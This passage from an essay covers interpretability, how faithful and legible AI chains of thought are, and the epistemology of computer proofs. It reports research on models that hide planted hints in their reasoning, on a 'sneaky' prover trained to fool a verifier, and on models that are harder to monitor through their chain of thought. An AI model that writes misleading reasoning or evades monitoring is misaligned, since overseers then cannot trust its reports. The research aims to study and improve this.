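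The decision tree that rejects numbers ending in 1 shows both the limits and the strength of Rudin's position. The tree's interpretability didn't justify its answers. But anyone who reads the rule can think of 11 and see that the rule is wrong, whereas the same mistake could stay hidden in a neural network for a long time.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximate explanation can still help doctors understand how a system behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions to others. This is fair in principle, since a map is useful even though it leaves things out. However, the experiments on reliance give little reason to expect that explanations will usually improve decisions.

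Rudin's approach is also harder to apply to language, where a model needs a huge number of parameters to work well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to build interpretability into training. It counts an attribution as faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model, such as by hiding words, and if training has prepared the model for such interventions. Without that preparation, a model may behave strangely when words are hidden only because it has never seen text like that. Faithful attribution is a more modest aim than a readable rule list, because a model could meet both conditions without anyone being able to follow its whole computation.

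The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be the goal. In her view, the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified results or freedom from discrimination. She argues that they should pursue those ends directly. To find out whether a lender's model discriminates, for example, they could compare its decisions on applicants who differ only in sex or race. The factorisation of 2021 supports her view, since we learned what we wanted to know from it without interpreting anything.

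One reply is that direct tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for. A researcher who looks at what a model relies on may discover a fault she had not considered, such as a classifier that reads the printed label on an X-ray. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also begins with purposes but reaches a less dismissive conclusion. He argues that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it stops them from working reliably in new settings or stops doctors from making good decisions with them. Researchers can investigate whether it does.

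London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. He quotes the expert-systems researcher William Swartout, who held that a justification should show why a system's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". By that standard, the fact that tetracycline blackens children's teeth would justify MYCIN's rule against prescribing it to them, but a good test record would not count as a justification. London objects that medicine often lacks such principles. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before researchers discovered in the 1970s how it works.

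In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that accuracy in a test doesn't help patients unless doctors use the system, and use it well. If doctors prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, designers have a reason to build the interpretable one. This is a good argument about adoption but a weaker one about patients' health, because the doctors' preference might be a mistake. The physicians Teach and Shortliffe surveyed also wanted explanations above all, but that doesn't show that explanations would have improved their diagnoses.

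London's argument works best where researchers can run a trial on patients like those who will receive the treatment. It is much weaker for a new hospital, a rare disease or a prediction that nobody can check for decades, because existing test results don't cover these cases. Who makes the final decision matters too. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

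## Written machine reasoning that looks like an argument

If a language model answers the question "Is 221 prime?" with "13 × 17 = 221, so no", a reader can take the line both as a justification of the answer and as an explanation of how the model reached it. The multiplication confirms the answer whatever happened inside the network. The explanation may still be false, because the model might have learned from its training text that 221 is not prime, and would then have given the same answer without the factors.

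A model's chain of thought can be read both ways because it comes before the answer and can affect it. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time and computes each from all the text so far, including its own. Once it has written "13 × 17 = 221", it can use that line much as a person uses a result she has written down. This differs from the sentence about the woodpecker's red crown, which a second network wrote after the first had identified the bird. But the question and the model's weights also affect every word, and the chain of thought may leave out some of what affected the answer.

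Training does little to change this. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out that prominent published methods for training reasoning models (language models that write long chains of thought) mainly reward correct final answers. For example, the company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with automatic rules that scored the answer and the format but ignored the content of the reasoning. This favours any text that helps the model reach the right answer, even if the text is wrong, misleading or unreadable.

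### Faithful, valid and legible

A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer, valid if its steps support the answer, and legible if a person can follow it. Each property can occur without the other two. These invented replies all conclude, correctly, that 221 is not prime:

| What the model writes | How it reached the answer | Which property the text has |
|---|---|---|
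| "ld1 p.39 → ¬P" | It guessed from the last digit | Faithful only |
| "$2^{220} \equiv 16$ (mod 221) → ¬P" | It remembered the answer | Valid only |
| "The digits of 221 add up to 6, so 3 divides it." | It remembered the answer | Legible only |

The top line is private shorthand for "the last digit is 1, and only 39% of three-digit numbers ending in 1 are prime". It accurately describes a guess, but those odds don't establish whether 221 is prime. The middle line relies on Fermat's theorem that dividing $2^{p-1}$ by an odd prime $p$ always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{220}$ by 221 leaves 16, so 221 can't be prime. The argument is correct, though most people couldn't follow it in that form. Anyone can follow the bottom line, but its argument is wrong because the digits of 221 add up to 5.

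Legibility, unlike validity, depends on the reader. A number theorist, for example, would have no trouble with the line about Fermat's theorem. Faithfulness depends on facts about the network that readers usually can't see.

### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so a common way to test faithfulness is to supply a cause themselves:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B.
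2. They ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as "A colleague of mine is fairly sure it's D."
3. If the model now answers D, they assume that the hint made the difference.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the number of acknowledgements divided by the number of changed answers. If the hint changes 100 answers and the model acknowledges it in 40 of those cases, the score is 40%. In the other 60, the model has typically written reasons for D as if it had worked the answer out.

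Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they showed that suggestions from a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of earlier correct answers, systematically influenced models that never mentioned these cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking chain of thought was not evidence that it was faithful.

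Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times, in about 29% of the runs with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted a model's acknowledgement rate better than its size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that made an answer look like one they had already given (35.5%), followed by hints in which the user suggested an answer (53.9%).

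These percentages depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a difference of a few points between two models means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss this way. A model may also change its answer by chance when someone repeats a question, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

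A high score shows only that a model tends to mention one planted influence. The rest of its text could still misdescribe how it reached the answer. Lanham and colleagues used a different test, which Young also describes. They cut chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts its third step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. How much the answer depended on the text varied considerably between tasks.

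Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Part of the difference may be that a model with a helpful hint can often find a proper argument for the same answer, which makes it harder to identify the hint as the cause. Either way, scientists can't count on a model's written reasoning to acknowledge the good ideas they give it.

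Users often see less than the researchers did. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers usually summarise reasons and leave little room for how the model arrived at them. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the developers provided only summaries of these models' reasoning.

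Newer models do not necessarily describe themselves more accurately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the previous model was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that testers found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

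### Correct answers with invalid steps

Puduppully and colleagues tested validity instead, and didn't try to measure faithfulness. They used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and records which quantities each step needs. In one problem, every manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine), every salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and every manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. How many organs does a salt marsh contain? There are 21 manatees, each with 21 glands and 18 ilea, so the answer is 21 × 39 = 819. (To keep the numbers small, iGSM retains only the remainder after division by 23, which is 14.)

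Another program can check a solution to such a problem line by line. It checks that the solution defines every quantity before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step produces the quantity in the question.

The researchers trained a small language model on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. On such problems, it almost always produced a correct answer with valid steps. On problems with 23 operations, its accuracy fell to 58%, and 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. In more than half of the invalid solutions, the only error was using a quantity that the step didn't call for. The grammar and arithmetic were correct, and a reader could easily miss the error.

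The checker is stricter than most teachers. In the manatee problem, it fails a solution that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea, even though the problem says there are as many manatees as glands. The 31.6% may therefore include some arguments that a mathematician would accept as skipping a step.

Next, the researchers trained a model on solutions in which they had shuffled 10% of the words in each sentence before the answer. None of its own solutions passed the check, but it got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, about the same as the original model. They also trained a model on solutions that belonged to different problems. It still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, whereas always answering zero would have scored about 15%. It did well mainly on short problems, though, and its accuracy on problems with 15 operations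 was only 20%.

A model can produce correct answers after text that is worthless as an argument, so a correct answer doesn't show that the steps before it are valid. The models that showed this are tiny by current standards, and a larger one might behave differently. But the OpenAI mathematics papers whose conclusions held up despite their mistakes suggest that larger models can have a similar problem.

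### Training a model for its reader

The best evidence that reasoning can become harder to read during training comes from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They took a model that already wrote fairly clear solutions to school mathematics problems and trained it further, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct.

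The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people took longer on the highly trained model's solutions than on those from less heavily trained models, and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

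To make the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much weaker verifier. Developing the verifier had taken about a thousandth of the computing power. Training alternated between two stages:

1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier rated highly.

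The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution reached the last step correctly and then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did the remaining arithmetic correctly, giving the father's age as 75.

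Without the sneaky role, a model could earn rewards by exploiting the verifier's weaknesses. When the researchers rewarded a model only for the verifier's approval, they found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions, although they warn that this pilot study had design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, training produced solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

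With the original pairing, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, and by the end they did as well as they had before any of this training. But the prover's own accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. If training for correctness had raised its score from 60% to 90%, for instance, training for the verifier would have raised it to about 75%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

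The experiment used easy problems with known answers, and readers given more than 45 seconds might find the style easier to follow. Still, it shows that legibility can decline when training doesn't reward it, and that a weaker AI system can sometimes replace a human reader. The second finding matters because people can't read the millions of solutions that training requires.

Roytburg and colleagues had weaker models read 84,396 chains of thought from 12 fully trained reasoning models. They gave a weaker model the first 2% of a chain that led to a correct answer, then 4%, and so on, and recorded when it could solve the problem itself. A chain that skips essential steps should help the weaker model less. More accurate reasoning models tended to write less helpful chains, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness, while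 Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the three most accurate, ranked first. The study compares different models rather than stages of training, so it can't show that training made any of them less legible, and it didn't test human readers.

Short chains weren't necessarily helpful either, since a text can be short because it is clear or because it omits the difficult part. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest chains, averaging 686 tokens (words or parts of words), and came seventh. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and came second.

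Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their legibility tax was higher than necessary because they had used the same text for both the model's working and its presentation. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to write up the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this proposal with a "translator" model that turns a finished solution into an easily checked form. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a tidy proof instead of their notebooks. The proof may be a poor record of how anyone found the result, but it is a better argument for it.

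### What a scientist can check

A mathematician who receives a readable proof from a language model can check each step without knowing whether the text is faithful to how the model reached its conclusion. Suppose she mentioned in her question that she expected the theorem to be true, and the model settled on that conclusion because of her remark. The proof would then be a rationalisation, but if she finds that its premises are true and every step follows, the theorem is still true. Kirchner and colleagues likewise separate explaining a model from making its solutions checkable.

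The hint experiments still give her a reason to check carefully, because a model that tends to agree with her will also produce arguments for her mistaken guesses, and some will look convincing. Clearly written arguments need checking too, as the example of the sum of the digits of 221 showed.

Faithfulness matters again when the argument depends on something the model did. If a chain of thought contains the line "I tested every case up to 10,000 and found no exception", that line is both a premise of the argument and a report of the model's work. To confirm it, a reader has to examine the program's records or rerun the test, because following the logic isn't enough.

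Scientific arguments often depend on hidden premises. For example, a model might analyse a drug trial and report an effect with a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur only 4% of the time if the drug did nothing. The calculation may be correct, but if the model tried 20 independent analyses and reported only the best one, the chance that at least one would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 is about 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), even for a useless drug. The biologist reading the report therefore needs to know how the model chose the analysis. If she can't rely on the text for this, she can choose one analysis in advance and apply it to new data.

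## Whether a proof that no person can read gives knowledge

If a language model writes a readable proof, a mathematician can check it however the model found it. But some proofs are too long for anyone to check this way. Mathematicians and philosophers began arguing in the 1970s about whether such proofs give knowledge. The proofs then came from programs that people had written line by line.

### The four-colour theorem

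In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. (Countries that touch only at a point may share a colour.) By Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's account, the problem occupied mathematicians for the next 124 years, until the two of them solved it with a computer in 1976.

Their proof follows a plan that Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published in 1879:

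1. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
2. Find an "unavoidable" list of arrangements of countries, meaning that every such map must contain at least one of them.
3. Show that each arrangement on the list is "reducible", meaning that it can't occur in the smallest map that needs five colours.

If the last two steps succeed, the map in the first step can't exist.

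Kempe's list consisted of countries with two, three, four or five neighbours. Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours has a country with three neighbours. Merging it with one of them gives a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for it, so the original map didn't need five. Kempe also dealt correctly with two and four neighbours, but his argument for five contained a mistake, which Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890.

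Appel and Haken kept the plan but needed a much longer list. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) gives 1,834 arrangements, while *The Crucial Role of Proof* (Womack, 1993) gives 1,478 for the set that the program tested. For each arrangement, the program went through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it and had to show that four colours were always enough for the arrangement inside too, if necessary after swapping colours outside. One ring of 13 countries had 66,430 colourings, and one of 14 had 199,291. The job took more than 1,200 hours on a large IBM computer.

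A person who spent one minute on each colouring and worked 40 hours a week would need over a year and a half for that single ring of 14. Appel and Haken thought someone could check by hand in a month or two that the list was unavoidable, but could not check by hand that every arrangement on it was reducible. The referees checked reducibility with a separate program.

Some mathematicians distrusted the handwritten part more than the computer's part. In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) report that Appel recalled an early talk where listeners over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was. Ulrich Schmidt did find an error in the written part in the 1980s, though Appel and Haken maintained that it did not affect the result.

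### Whether the computer ran an experiment

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it doesn't rest on experience. People traditionally thought that all mathematical knowledge was like this, whereas we know the boiling point of water only because someone measured it. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem was an exception. His argument goes roughly like this:

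1. A traditional mathematical proof is surveyable, which means that a mathematician can read it through and check it in a lifetime.
2. Nobody can survey the part of the four-colour proof that the computer carried out.
3. People therefore accept this part only because they believe that the computer and its program are reliable.
4. Their evidence for that belief is empirical, since it comes from physics, engineering and tests.
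5. So people know the theorem partly from experience, and by accepting the proof they bring experiment into mathematics.

Tymoczko didn't doubt the theorem, but he thought that mathematicians had changed what they meant by "proof" when they accepted it. To show how odd the change was, he imagined mathematicians on Mars who trust a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems that others can check, but sometimes he writes only that a proof is too long and that he has verified it. The others come to use "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was similar, except that we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

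Secco and Pereira complain that he used "survey" for two different things, and they borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler to separate them. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if she can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. Anyone who has followed Kempe's plan can see why an unavoidable list of reducible arrangements would prove the theorem, but no one can check each colouring.

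Paul Teller rejected the premise that a proof has to be surveyable. In his view, people want to survey a proof to tell whether it is correct, but a correct proof is still a proof even if nobody can follow it. Mathematicians have always extended their means of checking with pencil and paper, logarithm tables and calculators, and the computer was one more extension.

This seems right about the word "proof", but it doesn't answer the rest of Tymoczko's argument. A proof can be good even if our only evidence that it is good comes from experience. Secco and Pereira report that the logician Dag Prawitz takes this position, regarding theorems established by large computations as known only a posteriori (from experience). Such knowledge isn't necessarily less certain, though, and Prawitz adds that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

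Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the four-colour proof relies on empirical evidence, but denied that this was new. Tymoczko's conclusion assumed that a surveyable proof needs no such evidence, and they disputed this. Tymoczko's example of a priori knowledge was Gauss's method of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 in pairs. Detlefsen and Luker replied that a person who accepts the answer, 5,050, must believe the same things about her own calculation as about a computer's: that the method is sound, that it was set up correctly, that it was carried out without a slip, and that the number written down is the one the calculation gave.

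Margarita Levin made a similar point by imagining that the whole population of China does the calculations for a proof by hand. If Tymoczko accepts the result as a traditional proof, it is hard to see why he objects to a computer. If he doesn't, his objection has nothing to do with computers, and many long human proofs would also count as experiments. Womack concludes that more can go wrong with a computer than with pencil and paper, but that the difference is one of degree.

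In a 1998 reply, Tyler Burge argues that relying on a computer doesn't by itself require evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a mathematician is halfway through a proof and remembers that she proved a useful result that morning. She relies on her memory, but "my memory is reliable" isn't a premise of her proof. If it were, papers would have to include statements about their authors' memories. Burge holds that she is entitled to use what she remembers unless she has a reason to doubt it. He distinguishes this entitlement from a justification, for which a person has to be able to cite reasons (*Cognition through Understanding*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

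Burge counts memory as a resource for reasoning, along with eyesight when someone uses it to read a proof. He doesn't count a thermometer, because it supplies information that reasoning alone could not. He treats Appel and Haken's computer like memory, because it carried out their own reasoning faster than they could. He concludes that they were entitled to accept its output a priori, although they would have lost that entitlement if they had learned the machine was faulty.

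Tymoczko had also asked what mathematicians would do if a computer reported an incomprehensibly long proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. Most would surely suspect the computer. Burge can explain this, because all our experience of arithmetic working would be a strong reason to doubt the result. But the reaction also fits Tymoczko's view that we weigh the computer's reliability as evidence.

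Calling a computer proof empirical also risks confusing it with a much weaker kind of evidence. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, pointed out that extensive calculations had supported the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations tested only some of infinitely many cases, whereas Appel and Haken's program tested every arrangement on a finite list that a written argument showed to be complete.

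### Two longer proofs

Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof. He had narrowed the infinitely many arrangements to about 5,000 and used computers to check those by verifying more than 100,000 inequalities.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a dozen referees, while most journals use one to three. The code and its data filled three gigabytes, so the referees checked for consistency and studied the reasoning behind the programs instead of reading every line. In 2003, after years of work, they reported that they had found no errors and were 99% certain that the proof was sound. But they couldn't certify it, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

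This was a lot of checking by ordinary standards. In 1993 another journal had published Wu-Yi Hsiang's 100-page proof of the same conjecture, and mathematicians soon found errors in it. A reader in 2003 arguably had better grounds for believing Hales's uncertified proof than for believing many certified ones. Hales wasn't satisfied, and started a project to translate the entire proof into a formal language so that a proof assistant could check each step. He estimated that it would take one person 20 years. He and his collaborators finished in 2014.

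The second proof concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which $a^2+b^2=c^2$. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues showed that you can paint every whole number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

The positive half has a short certificate, a list of 7,824 colours, which a simple program can check by confirming that every triple contains both colours. The negative half has to exclude all of the roughly $10^{2355}$ ways of painting 7,825 numbers. A program did this by finding contradictions that each rule out huge numbers of paintings. The resulting proof took up 200 terabytes and was the longest in the history of mathematics at the time, according to Scientific American's *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All*. Someone who read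 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to finish it, so a separate program checked it.

The two cases differ in what people had to trust. Hales's referees had to judge whether programs written for that one problem did what he intended. In the Pythagorean case, mistakes in the program that searched for the proof would not have mattered as long as the checker was sound.

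### Trusting machines and trusting colleagues

Mathematicians also rely on proofs that they haven't read. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof spread over 15,000 pages. *Last Person Standing* (2009) describes a project to shorten it to about 3,000. Even a single paper can be too difficult for most mathematicians to follow. Plus Magazine cites Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is over 100 pages long and assumes highly advanced number theory.

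The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that much knowledge has this structure. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or personally vouched for every part. Hardwig saw two ways to describe such a case. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, because she has good reason to think that others have it, or no individual knows the result and only the group does. If we reject both, we have to say nobody knows the result, and the same would be true of much of modern science and mathematics.

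Hardwig's point applies quite literally to the four-colour theorem. In *the four color theorem*, Lipton (2009) tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof but admits that he has no first-hand knowledge of it. He knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming, and admires Haken's modesty about how much credit the two deserved. "Someone like that deserves to be right," he writes. He is partly joking, but a colleague's honesty and care are real evidence if you can't check her work yourself.

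We can't rely on a computer's honesty as we do on a colleague's, but computers also lack some human weaknesses. In 1969 Elsie Cerutti and Philip Davis had a computer prove an old theorem of geometry by working through an expression with 3,072 terms, until it printed "DE = 0". They asked what would happen if an annoyed programmer had simply told the machine to print that line. They answered that people who calculate by hand also get tired, forget things and want a particular result. In either case, others can inspect the work and repeat it. Rerunning the same program is a weak check, though, because a mistake in it will produce the same wrong answer each time. A second program written by someone else gives much better evidence, as the referees of the four-colour proof seem to have realised.

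A colleague can also answer questions about a doubtful step by explaining it another way, which sometimes exposes a gap. Mathematicians can be reluctant to accept a proof when such explanations fail. Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist, announced a proof of the *abc* conjecture, but Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word* reported that nobody else could explain its central ideas. His strong record persuaded people to take the proof seriously, but not that it was right. Mochizuki's position was close to that of Tymoczko's Simon, and mathematicians did not accept the proof on his word.

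### Why a language model needs a proof checker

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey ask whether a person can know a mathematical fact a priori because a computer has reported it, without checking the proof herself. They use Burge's account to distinguish older computer proofs from the outputs of neural networks.

They think that Appel and Haken could, because their program was "mathematically transparent" to them. Appel and Haken knew the procedure and how the code carried it out. At any moment they could in principle have said which arrangement the computer was working on and what it was doing, which was what they would have done by hand.

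Suppose that a mathematician trains a neural network to do the program's job, tests it on new examples, and finds no mistakes. She runs it on Appel and Haken's list, and it approves every arrangement within a minute. But she doesn't know what procedure the trained network follows, so she can't say that it has done her reasoning for her. Its record gives her good inductive grounds for belief, like those for expecting a reliable car to start. Duede and Davey deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge. Burge took a similar view of a genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

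A language model is opaque in the same way, even though it writes in sentences. People can still gain knowledge with its help if they can check what it produces. Duede and Davey's example is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For $n=2$, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. For $n=8$, the largest known cap set had 496 lists. Researchers then had a language model write programs to construct cap sets, scored the results, and fed the better programs back to the model. One program produced a cap set of 512 lists.

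Any two lists determine the only third list that could break the rule, so checking the set means confirming that the third list is missing for each of 130,816 pairs. Duede and Davey write that a person can easily do this. Most people would probably use a few lines of code, but Duede and Davey consider that no worse, since the code would only do what the person would have done.

The difficult case is a proof that a language model has written and no person could ever read. Here they argue as follows:

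1. The model's proof is stored in a formal language, as a series of small steps.
2. A proof checker goes through it and accepts every step.
3. The checker is transparent. We could in principle say that it is now on step 15,435 and is confirming that "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B", just as a person would.
4. So we are entitled a priori to accept the checker's report that the proof is correct.
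5. If a correct proof of a statement exists, the statement is true.

We therefore know the theorem a priori, even though the model is opaque and the proof is unreadable. This knowledge comes from the checker, and the language model's statement that it has found a proof adds nothing to it. If the model outputs a theorem but can't produce the proof, we again have to judge the theorem by how reliable the model has been.

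Unlike the four-colour proof, such a proof may have no plan that anyone can grasp. In Bassler's terms, it could be neither locally nor globally surveyable. Duede and Davey's argument doesn't require either kind of surveyability, because a checker can confirm each step without using an overall plan of the proof.

### Objections to the last step

Duede and Davey acknowledge that people had to test the computer and the program before Appel and Haken could treat the machine as doing their reasoning. But they argue that the tests only put the two men in a position to use the computer, and that the mathematics it carried out gave them their grounds for believing the theorem. This reply has some merit. A mathematician may need glasses to read a proof, but her optician's measurements aren't among her reasons for believing the theorem.

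The comparison with memory is weaker than it looks. People rely on memory from childhood without testing it, and couldn't test it without relying on it, but they can test new software before they rely on it. Suppose two mathematicians run the same new checker on the same proof, and only the first has tested the checker thoroughly. Neither has any particular reason to think it faulty, but only the first seems to know that the proof is correct. If so, the tests partly justify the first mathematician's belief, and Tymoczko was at least partly right that the knowledge depends on experience.

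Another difficulty is that the checker isn't transparent to most people who rely on it. A number theorist who uses Lean may never have looked at its kernel's code. She depends on others who have, and Hardwig would say she can know the theorem because they do. Burge can go further, since he thinks we can be entitled a priori to accept what other people tell us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* notes that he developed his account of computer proofs from this earlier work on relying on what others say.

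But that reply creates a problem for the argument against language models. A colleague's brain is as opaque as a neural network, and nobody can name the procedure it follows when she judges that a proof is correct. If we may take her word a priori, we need a reason not to take the model's. One possible answer is that language models have often presented wrong proofs with confidence, which gives us a specific reason to doubt them. The two would then differ only in their records, however, and we would have to trust a model that stopped making such mistakes as we trust the colleague. Duede and Davey need to explain why opacity matters in itself, and their paper does so for programs and geniuses but not for ordinary colleagues.

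Whether knowledge of a theorem counts as a priori may not matter much to someone who wants to use it. She needs to know how likely the check is to be wrong. Duede and Davey's practical conclusion on that question still holds despite these objections, since a small checker is far easier to test and inspect than a language model. They don't discuss in any detail how a kernel can fail, or whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

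Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that people attach too much importance to such checks. A proof can pass one and still be worthless to mathematicians, they say, because the theorem may be trivial or unconnected to anything they care about, or because nobody can learn from the proof why the theorem is true. They quote the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose mostly because people wanted to understand the theorem, which they already believed.

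Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that a proof can be valuable without being formally correct. Kempe's proof, for example, was wrong but contained the two ideas that Appel and Haken built on. Weatherall and Wolfson add that logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so those arguments were not good only because someone could formalise them.

None of this contradicts Duede and Davey, who ask only whether we can know that a theorem is true. Weatherall and Wolfson say that justification isn't their main subject. But they go too far when they write that a proof no human can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing. Once people know that a theorem is true, they can stop looking for counterexamples and use it to prove other things, as they do with the four-colour theorem. The 2005 formal proof of that theorem also required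 some new mathematics. Since Hales's project finished, nobody has had to spend years refereeing his programs.

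## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

Duede and Davey's argument depends on the proof checker working and on the formal statement meaning what people think it means. In 2026, AI systems began to produce formal proofs millions of lines long, and mathematicians had to find out how far they could rely on the checkers and the formal statements. The best-known of these proofs use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013.

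### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a short theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) : ∃ c : Nat, 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * c :=
  ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

In English, it reads: "Let *a* and *b* be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Then there is a natural number *c* such that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*c*. Proof: take *c* to be *a* + *b*, and leave the arithmetic to a program called omega." This is the earlier proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The sign `:=` separates the statement from the proof.

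Every object in Lean has a type, as in many programming languages. The number 5 has the type `Nat` and a piece of text has the type `String`, so Lean rejects a program that multiplies text by 5. Lean also treats each statement as a type whose objects are the statement's proofs. An author proves a theorem by constructing an object of the right type, so Lean only has to check the object's type to check the proof.

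What counts as a proof depends on the form of the statement. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that a number with some property exists can also be a pair, containing the number and a proof that it has the property. That is why the proof above has two parts between its angle brackets. If the first part were `a * b` instead of `a + b`, the second would have to prove that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*ab*, which is false when *a* and *b* are both 1.

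Lean processes the file in stages:

1. It fills in details that the author left out and runs helper programs, called tactics, that write parts of the proof. Omega is a tactic for arithmetic with whole numbers.
2. This produces a proof term, which is the complete proof written out in a small logical language.
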